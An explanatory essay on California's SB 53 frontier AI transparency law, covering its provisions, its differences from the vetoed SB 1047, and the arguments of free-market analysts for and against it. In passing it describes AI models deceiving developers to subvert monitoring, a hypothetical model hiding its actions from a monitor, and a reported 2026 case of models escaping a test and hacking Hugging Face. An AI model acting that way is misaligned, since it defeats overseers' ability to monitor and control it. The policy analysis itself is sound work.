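# How free-market analysts, investors and AI developers received California's SB 53

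## What does SB 53 require, and how did it follow from SB 1047?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the companies that train the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the law, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In a statement published by the California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation.

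Exactly a year before that signing, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 compared it with SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, includes letters from both groups. In these letters, the AI developer Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding SB 1047's technical mandates, while three business and technology associations repeated an objection they had made to SB 1047.

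### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and to expensively modified versions of them. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol that met its duty to take reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision; and other harms of similar gravity. The developer would also have needed the ability to shut the model down completely, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained.

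Under SB 1047, outside auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. A senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the state Attorney General, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve new regulations, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

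SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, before any damages. The bill also would have prohibited releasing a model that was too dangerous, so a company could have violated it even after publishing every required document.

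In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for applying stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act.

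### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help with a replacement (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and has since gone to work for Anthropic. Their group published a draft report for public comment in March 2025. The governor's office released the final version on 17 June with an announcement titled *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

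*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended starting with policies that produce evidence, though it took no position on any particular bill. Evidence about the worst risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of human control, was growing but incomplete, and experts interpreted it very differently. Lawmakers might write useless rules if they acted too early, or act after the damage if they waited too long. Because developers know more about their own models than anyone else does, the report recommended that the state protect employees who speak up, collect reports of things that go wrong, and require developers to disclose what they know.

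That is the "trust" in "trust but verify", the group's phrase for its approach. To support the "verify" part, the group cited tobacco and oil companies, which had held internal research on the harms of their products while the public heard something more comforting. Independent assessment might have exposed the discrepancy sooner. The group said it did not assume AI companies had the same motives, but it found that they disclosed little. It cited a 2024 index in which major developers scored 31 percent on average for transparency about how they reduce risks. It also argued that disclosure alone "is often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms", and it wanted outside evaluators to have legal protection when they test models for flaws.

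SB 53 adopted more of the first part of this programme than of the second. The law requires disclosure and incident reporting, and it protects whistleblowers. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but amendments in September 2025 removed that requirement, and the enacted text contains no protection for outside researchers. The law also departs from the working group's advice on which developers to cover. The group cautioned against deciding coverage by company size, because small developers can build influential and potentially risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example. The trade associations later quoted this passage against the bill.

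Singer and colleagues (2026) read SB 53 more generously in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. They described it as a scheme that lets companies design their own risk management and empowers public bodies to check the companies' claims, but wrote that California would need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

### Who the law covers

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), classifies companies by two thresholds. The first is 10^26 operations used in training, the same number as in SB 1047, but SB 53 drops the earlier bill's training-cost test. A general-purpose model above that threshold is a "frontier model", and a company that has trained one, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the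 threshold by splitting the work into stages.

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to these large developers.

SB 53 does not resolve Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. It still targets the biggest models and adds a test for the biggest companies, so a small, specialised and dangerous model would escape it, as it would have escaped SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mostly in how much it requires of the companies it covers.

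Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
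- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, falling share prices do not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that was already public in much the same form, lawful federal activity, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The law does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or job losses.

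### The published documents

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
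3. applying safeguards in light of the results;
4. reviewing results and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new disclosure;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
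8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that the company carries out all of these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

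SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's thresholds and safeguards. Each company chooses its own, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow them. This gives the company's framework some legal force, unlike a voluntary policy, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones. The law partly guards against this by requiring the framework to address every listed item and the company to publish its reasons for each material change, but a company can still weaken its framework openly.

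The second document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to hire outside evaluators. A company that publishes this material in a "system card" or "model card", the technical document that developers often issue with a new model, has met the requirement.

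Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt.

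### Incidents, internal use and whistleblowers

All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
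- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

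Only the fourth kind of incident can arise before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged, so the incident system provides less early warning than a quick summary of it suggests. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and did nothing with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading. SB 1047 would have counted that theft as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

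Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They may give the office some warning of risks before a model's release, since a company can run a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it, and no transparency report is due until then. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports are open to public-records requests. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents with the identifying details removed.

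The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, not contractors. A frontier developer may not silence these employees or punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

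A large frontier developer that breaks the publication, reporting or honesty rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller developers have duties under these rules but face no fine under the act for ignoring them.

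### One company at two sizes

Suppose a company had revenue of $2 billion in 2025 and on 1 March 2026 releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its framework must already be on its website. By the release date it must publish a transparency report with the basic facts and the risk summaries, and every three months it must send the state its summaries on internal use. On 10 April its engineers discover that the model, at work inside the company and not in a test, has been hiding its actions from a monitoring system in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The company must report this by 25 April, and sooner to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. If it misses the deadline, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the violation, or 0.05 percent of its annual revenue.

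Now give the same company, with the same model, revenue of $50 million.

| Duty or penalty | $2 billion in revenue | $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about the model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries on internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents (15 days or 24 hours) | Yes | Yes |
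| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No |

The model is equally dangerous in both columns. The smaller company must still send the state a report by 25 April, but it faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't. If a parent company with $2 billion in revenue controls the smaller company, the affiliate rule moves it to the left-hand column. Neither company would have any of these duties, whatever its revenue, if it had never trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

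### From the veto to the law's first day

The legislative dates below come from LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *CA SB53* (2025), and the effective date comes from *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces the working group's three leaders.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
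- 18 March 2025: the working group releases its draft report.
- 28 May 2025: the Senate passes an early version of SB 53, 37 to 0.
- 17 June 2025: the working group releases its final report.
- 5 September 2025: the Assembly amends the bill for the last time.
- 12 September 2025: the Assembly passes it, 59 to 7.
- 13 September 2025: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29 to 8.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
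- 1 January 2026: the law takes effect.

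## Why did some free-market analysts accept SB 53?

The free-market analysts who accepted SB 53 did so mainly because it makes companies explain how they manage risk but lets them choose their own safeguards. Dean Ball, a policy writer, made this case in the most detail. He had been an early critic of SB 1047 and had helped write a draft federal bill to override state laws like it, which a co-author announced in From the New World's *making sb 1047 illegal*. In August 2025 he gave SB 53 qualified approval.

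Ball had worked at think tanks that generally favour markets. His biography in the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 25*, a podcast from a conservative and libertarian legal group, lists posts at the Manhattan Institute, Stanford's Hoover Institution and George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He then worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and in 2025 became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank.

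### Ball's August 2025 essay

Ball reviewed recent state AI legislation in *What's up with the States?*, an article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wanted readers to know what Congress would displace if it returned to preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but Ball thought most of them were not worth worrying about and counted only several dozen that would substantively regulate AI.

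Ball looked closely at laws on AI in mental health care and at two bills on frontier AI: SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar measure then awaiting the governor's decision. The mental health laws appalled him. Illinois had banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it, and had defined therapy to include any service designed to improve a person's mental health. Ball asked how a chatbot company could obey that when a lonely user wanted help with a low mood. He thought such laws mostly protected therapists and school staff from competition.

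Ball approved of SB 53 partly because it compared well with other AI legislation. He wrote that he was "much more alarmed" by the mental health laws, and he also worried about other AI bills in the California legislature. He found SB 53 technically sophisticated and thought its drafters mostly understood what AI developers can do.

But he had positive reasons too. He had already been advocating public disclosure by frontier developers, along with what he called entity-based regulation, meaning rules that depend on the characteristics of a company and not on those of a model. A threshold of this kind can catch the largest developers with little risk to startups. (SB 53 is a hybrid on this point, since it has a computing threshold too.)

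He also liked that developers would write their own rules. The bill did not prescribe technical safeguards or require officials to review or approve a company's plan, so companies could try different ways of managing risk.

His remaining reason was that he thought SB 53 and RAISE were just regulatory enough to give the United States an alternative to the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Ball considered the code much more intensive than SB 53 and put the word "voluntary" in quotation marks when he described it. He thought the United States could use its industrial and diplomatic power to promote its own standard abroad, including to the EU.

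SB 53 was stricter than the code about publication. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an early September 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, noted that the code required signatories to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. Most frontier companies other than Meta had signed the code, so for them SB 53's main addition was the requirement to publish.

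### What "pseudoregulatory" means

Ball called the two bills "pseudoregulatory", which he explained as "public regulation of private regulation". The private regulation is the company's own safety plan, which the state requires the company to have, publish and follow.

Under SB 53, a developer might write that before each release it will test whether the new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that it will hold the model back if the score exceeds a certain level. The developer chooses both the test and the level, but once it has published the plan, skipping the test breaks the law. A conventional regulator would have chosen the test and perhaps the level too. Staff of the California State Assembly made a similar point when they told legislators that SB 53 took "a very light-touch approach".

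Ball saw this design as both the bill's main attraction and one of its main dangers. A later legislature that wanted to control AI development could build on it by lengthening the list of things a plan must contain, or by making the items more specific, until the state was in effect writing the plan. He thought the text was already moving in that direction. The bill required developers to describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident, including whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model they controlled, whom they would notify and how quickly. Formally, this only requires disclosure, but a company that has to state publicly whether it has a shutdown procedure will feel some pressure to have one.

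### His other objections

Ball doubted that the bill focused on the right risks. It covered mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which he did not regard as the main harms AI was causing the public at the time. Once a state's first AI law focuses on one set of dangers, later laws tend to do the same. But he found the bill's risks "believable enough", and he thought governments should take unlikely disasters seriously.

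The version Ball read still contained the audit requirement, which he expected to make companies' plans less substantive over time. Auditing works in accounting, where there are hard facts to check, but he thought it tends to become box-ticking in other fields. A company that expects that kind of audit has a reason to fill its plan with commitments that are easy to meet.

Ball also thought the definition of a critical safety incident was too broad. One category covered a model that deceived its own developer, except in experiments meant to provoke deception. He predicted "a ton of mandatory reports". For example, a coding model that falsely told an engineer it had run a test might have counted as deceiving its developer, however trivial the matter. Ball proposed deleting the category or limiting it to deception that posed a material risk.

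Another complaint was that a statute locks in the assumptions of the year it is passed. In 2025 frontier developers made purely digital systems, but by 2030 they might build robots, or the models that run them, and a robot in a school may need different rules from a robot in a factory. The drafters had not been thinking about robots, and Ball worried that their law could become the first set of rules for them "almost by mistake".

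He ended his long list of doubts by asking whose problems the bills would solve, and found no especially compelling answer. He seems to have accepted SB 53 anyway because of the drafters' restraint, which he thought deserved praise whether or not one agreed with the substance.

### How the September text compares

Ball was judging the August version of the bill, which grew out of amendments that Senator Scott Wiener had announced on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That version called the company's plan a "safety and security protocol", and developers would have sent their incident reports to the Attorney General. Within weeks of Ball's essay, legislators changed several of the provisions he had criticised.

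| Ball's complaint | The text he reviewed | The enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits would become box-ticking | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Too many reports of deception | Covers deception of the developer outside experiments meant to provoke it | Covers only deception that subverts controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Response plans too prescriptive | Asks about shutdown ability, notification and timing | Asks how the company identifies and responds to incidents |
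| Wrong risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crimes, loss of control | The same kinds of risk |
| Easy to tighten later | No barrier to tightening | No barrier, and the findings anticipate further legislation |

The change to the deception category closely resembles the wording Ball had suggested, but there is no evidence that he caused it or the removal of the audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weakened after the technology industry lobbied. According to Transformer, industry opponents complained about needless paperwork, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. Legislators were therefore hearing something like Ball's objection from companies with far more at stake.

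The amendments also went further than Ball had asked, so the bill he had accepted was somewhat stronger than the one Newsom signed. The August version required developers to report the theft of a model's weights and the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capability. Ball listed both requirements without singling out either for criticism. The enacted law requires developers to report theft only if death or injury follows, and it does not list crossing a threshold as a reportable incident. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

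The new wording on deception was probably an improvement. A state office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one, and the new wording still covers a model that sabotages its own monitoring. But a narrow list of incidents can leave out events the public would expect it to include. A year later, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not covered a hack by OpenAI's own models.

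The case for dropping the audits is weaker. Ball gave a good reason to expect mediocre audits, but a mediocre audit might still catch a company that had skipped a test it had promised to run. Transformer concluded that without auditors, catching such a company would depend almost entirely on someone inside speaking up. Companies also have a reason to write vague plans whether or not they are audited.

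### A forecast and a doubt

In the same Transformer article, Ball estimated a roughly 75 percent chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. Newsom signed it on September 29.

Ball did not expect the law to ease public worries about AI. Many Americans feared losing their jobs, or were worried about chatbots that had helped teenagers take their own lives, and he doubted that the average person would trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk". He added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", especially while Washington had no coherent policy. In his August essay, he had already predicted that the public would not feel that the state had regulated AI and that the sponsors would be back with more bills.

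### The argument that disclosure intrudes least

After the signing, Ball proposed a federal law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He wrote that its disclosure rule for frontier developers built on the California law, and explained why he preferred disclosure to other kinds of regulation.

Ball thought there was enough real-world evidence that frontier models could give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. Although nobody knew when or how far these dangers would materialise, he considered them large enough to justify modest action. But he argued that if government told developers how to reduce the dangers, its rules would probably cause more problems than they solved. The remaining option was to require developers to assess and reduce the risks themselves, and to tell the public how they do it. Most frontier developers already wrote documents describing this, so he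 expected the extra burden to be small.

SB 53 still sets no minimum standard for these plans, so a company that publishes a weak one and follows it faces no consequences under the law. Disclosure reduces risk only if somebody acts on the information.

Ball's answer relied partly on the courts. He thought the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people can sue, already applied to AI companies and would serve well for at least the next few years. Disclosure could help the courts. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies might later show judges and juries what counts as reasonable care in the industry. But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, and compensation is a poor substitute for preventing the catastrophes that SB 53 concerns.

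Some advocates of stricter rules argued that disclosure was not enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cited the finding of Newsom's own working group that transparency alone is insufficient. Ball shows that disclosure is an easy first step to defend because it costs little and interferes little, but this does not really refute the objection, since such a rule can still leave most of the danger in place.

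Unlike SB 53, his federal plan would have set the threshold by a company's annual spending on AI research and development. His example was Safe Superintelligence, which was spending heavily and intended to release no product until it reached "superintelligence". Such a company may have too little revenue for California's heavier duties to apply, but a spending threshold could include it.

Ball would also have required the developers of widely used chatbots to publish a model specification, a document that sets out how a company intends its model to behave, and to explain in it any changes they make for children. He thought these matters concerned American families most, so this part of the plan addresses his doubt that SB 53 would reassure them.

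In return, states would have lost the power to pass certain AI laws for three years, including new disclosure mandates for AI developers. Ball (2025) wrote out the full statute in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, and its stated purposes included avoiding "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". He was therefore endorsing California's method while proposing to stop other states from copying it. Ball thought an acceptable rule from one state could still become a problem if many states wrote their own. Newsom, by contrast, had promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

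### Ball's move to OpenAI

All the views described so far date from 2025, when Ball worked for a think tank. In June 2026 he announced in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* that he would lead a new team at the company, Strategic Futures, and work on its frontier AI policy and internal governance. He called the frontier lab "a new kind of institution under the sun" and said he wanted to help shape it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company and Ball would not always agree. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, gave his start date as 6 July and said he would remain a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

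Ball wrote his assessment of SB 53 more than ten months before he started the job, and it conflicted with what OpenAI wanted at the time. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, whereas Ball wanted an American standard that could compete with the EU's code. He was therefore probably not just repeating the company's position, though this doesn't rule out every influence on him.

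Since July 2026, Ball has had a direct interest in how governments regulate his employer, OpenAI, and readers should weigh his later writing on the subject with that in mind. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was seeking a tougher version after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The request came seven weeks after Ball started at OpenAI, but it is not evidence of his own view of SB 53.

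### Other analysts who accepted the law

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, reached a similar verdict for slightly different reasons. Its commentary *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published after the signing, called SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. The foundation liked that the law sets no rigid technical requirements and requires no approval before release. It also liked the law's use of existing national and international standards, which could keep rules consistent from place to place.

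Reason praised the law for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Ball, by contrast, had complained that the law concerned dangers the public was not yet experiencing. Both descriptions are partly right, because SB 53 addresses disasters that have mostly not happened but does so by gathering information. Legislators can wait for that information before they write stricter rules.

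The foundation's reservations were practical. It expected the computing threshold to go out of date as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing. It put the doubling time for training efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take only an eighth as many four years later. It would then fall far below the threshold while being just as dangerous, and older, less efficient models would still be above it. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

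Reason also worried about the quarterly summaries on internal use, a requirement that survived the amendments. The summaries are due even when nothing has changed, and Reason warned that they could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the Office of Emergency Services analysed them and shared what it learned. Ball had similarly feared that audits would become a formality. Reason added that if the filings did become routine, legislators might conclude that transparency had failed and turn to heavier regulation.

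The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, published John Bailey's assessment, *Regulating the Frontier*, on 22 October 2026. By then SB 53 had been in force for nearly ten months, and New York and Illinois had enacted their own frontier AI laws. Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. He also valued it because it holds developers to safety commitments.

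The argument about speed is probably the strongest one for disclosure. If a statute names a particular safety test, the test may be useless in two years, whereas a company can revise its own framework whenever its methods change. But the same argument counts against the fixed parts of SB 53, especially the computing threshold that worried Reason. Bailey's endorsement of the law as a starting point was also limited, because lawmakers may go further. Ball had counted that possibility among the law's defects.

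## Why did other free-market analysts reject it?

The free-market analysts who rejected SB 53 thought either that its burdens would outweigh its benefits or that California was the wrong government to pass it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes emerging technologies, made the first argument in detail. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the second, though mostly against other bills.

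Chilson wrote two posts about SB 53 in his newsletter, Out of Control, as the legislature approached its final votes. The first was about the definition of catastrophic risk. In the second, *More on SB 53*, he granted that the bill was "less onerous and problematic than SB 1047" because it left out the earlier bill's rules on how companies develop their models, which he had thought vague and impossible to follow. But he thought that the risks were small, that SB 53 would do little to reduce them, and that its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size.

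He didn't estimate the costs or the benefits, so his verdict depends mostly on how likely the disasters seem. Ball found them believable enough to justify a modest rule, but Chilson didn't, and even an inexpensive reporting duty is hard to defend for someone who shares his view. He still offered the legislature a list of narrow fixes that he said would preserve the bill's transparency goals. The enacted law includes none of the fixes he spelled out in the second post.

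### The definition of catastrophic risk

Chilson said the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was inadequate but fixable, and he called the problem a "fundamental mischaracterization of risk". In the second post, he also criticized "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" and "no meaningful human oversight" as vague standards that he expected employees to exploit in court.

The enacted law doesn't define any of these phrases. If a company lets a model order and pay for supplies, and an employee checks one payment in a hundred, lawyers could argue for a long time over whether that is meaningful oversight.

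But the phrases matter less in the law than Chilson suggested, because each comes with a second condition, such as actual injury or a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company will rarely have to decide a borderline case about "control" alone. It will more often have to judge whether a disaster that has never happened is "foreseeable and material", and the law gives little guidance on how to do that.

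### Models that strangers modify

The duty to publish a transparency report also covers substantially modified models, and Chilson asked whether that includes models modified by someone other than the original developer. If a company releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download the model and retrain it, perhaps anonymously. He read the bill as requiring the original developer to update its report when this happens or face fines, and he proposed adding one sentence to rule this out.

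The law's wording doesn't really support that reading. A developer must issue the report before or while "deploying" a model, which means making it available to a third party. When a stranger retrains an open model and posts the result, the stranger is the one making the new version available, and the original developer has deployed only the original. Adding Chilson's sentence would have been harmless but would mostly have confirmed what the law already implies.

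It is less clear whether the stranger has to file a report. Chilson thought not, because the law covers only people who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A commenter on the post challenged this, pointing out that the law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning.

A hospital chain with $2 billion in revenue might download a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and retrain it on medical records with another 10^23. If only the chain's own computing counts, it has used a thousandth of the threshold and has no obligations under SB 53. If the original run counts too, the total is slightly over 3 × 10^26, and the chain is a large frontier developer that must write a frontier AI framework. The first reading, which is Chilson's, fits the text better, since the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing that "the person has used". But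 it also means that if someone strips the safeguards from an open model with a little retraining, nobody has to publish anything about the result, a gap that Chilson did not dwell on.

### Could the whistleblower rules delay layoffs?

Chilson thought the bill's whistleblower rules had received too little scrutiny. He reported that some people called SB 53 the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act" ("doomers" is a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in disaster). His own phrase was "layoff shield". An employee who was about to lose their job could file a whistleblower claim and ask a court for an injunction to stop the dismissal. The court would need only "reasonable cause" to grant it, and the company could not have it suspended during an appeal. Chilson, who noted that he was not a labour lawyer, expected that this could delay a dismissal for months on very little evidence and push companies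 to settle weak claims.

He described those two provisions correctly, and both are in the enacted law, but other provisions limit them. Only employees who work on safety risks have the new right, so a sales manager cannot use it. The employee must also show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, for example by punishing them for a protected report. Reasonable cause to believe that a model is dangerous is not enough. Chilson wanted the bill to require some initial evidence connecting the report to the dismissal, and this standard seems to require that already.

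Suppose an engineer who tests models for help with biological weapons tells her manager in March that the company skipped a test its framework had promised. In April the company cuts 200 jobs, including hers. She can ask a court to keep her in the job, and the timing may persuade the judge. The law allows dismissal for conduct unrelated to the claim, so the company could have dismissed her if it had caught her selling trade secrets. The layoff is a harder case, because an employee who loses her job to a budget cut hasn't done anything that would count as "conduct". An engineer who heard rumours of cuts might also send in a report beforehand to protect her job. So Chilson's scenario could happen, though only with a narrow group of employees.

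But Chilson's objection is mostly to California employment law, which already posed the same problem for employers. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, in a version dated a year before SB 53 took effect, has nearly identical injunction rules for ordinary whistleblowers: the same "reasonable cause" standard, the same bar on suspending the order during an appeal, and the same exception for unrelated conduct. The standard dates from a 2017 law, SB 306. Before that, employees had to show that they would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. The law firm Goodwin warned in *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017) that employers might have to take an employee back and work with them through many months of litigation.

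SB 53 extends the general whistleblower rules in two ways. First, those rules protect people who report a violation of law, while SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger that may be legal. Second, SB 53 gives companies new legal duties, and the general rules should protect employees who report a breach of them, such as a sales manager who reports that the company has ignored its own framework.

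In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch criticised the same provisions for protecting too few people. Ganz researches whistleblowing in AI, and Koch founded an organisation that supports insiders at AI companies. They objected that only a vaguely defined subset of employees may report a catastrophic risk as such, and that late amendments removed protection for the outside organisations that evaluate models. A company can silence those evaluators with a non-disclosure agreement.

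Ganz and Koch pointed out that companies mostly have to report incidents only after harm occurs, so an employee who speaks up may be the state's only early warning. That is a good reason to accept some of the cost that worried Chilson.

### Internal reports as evidence

Chilson also worried about the records that the whistleblower rules create. At least once a quarter, a large developer must share the reports from its anonymous internal channel, along with its responses, with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. He called this a "discovery goldmine", referring to the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. A shareholder suing the board for failing to oversee the company could use the quarterly briefings to prove that the directors knew about a problem. Chilson expected companies to respond with defensive paperwork instead of better safety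 practices.

He proposed that the law protect lawyers' confidential advice, keep summaries of the reports away from private plaintiffs, and send most reports to a committee of the board. The enacted law does none of this. It exempts whistleblower reports from public-records requests, but the exemption covers copies held by the state and does not keep a company's own files out of a lawsuit.

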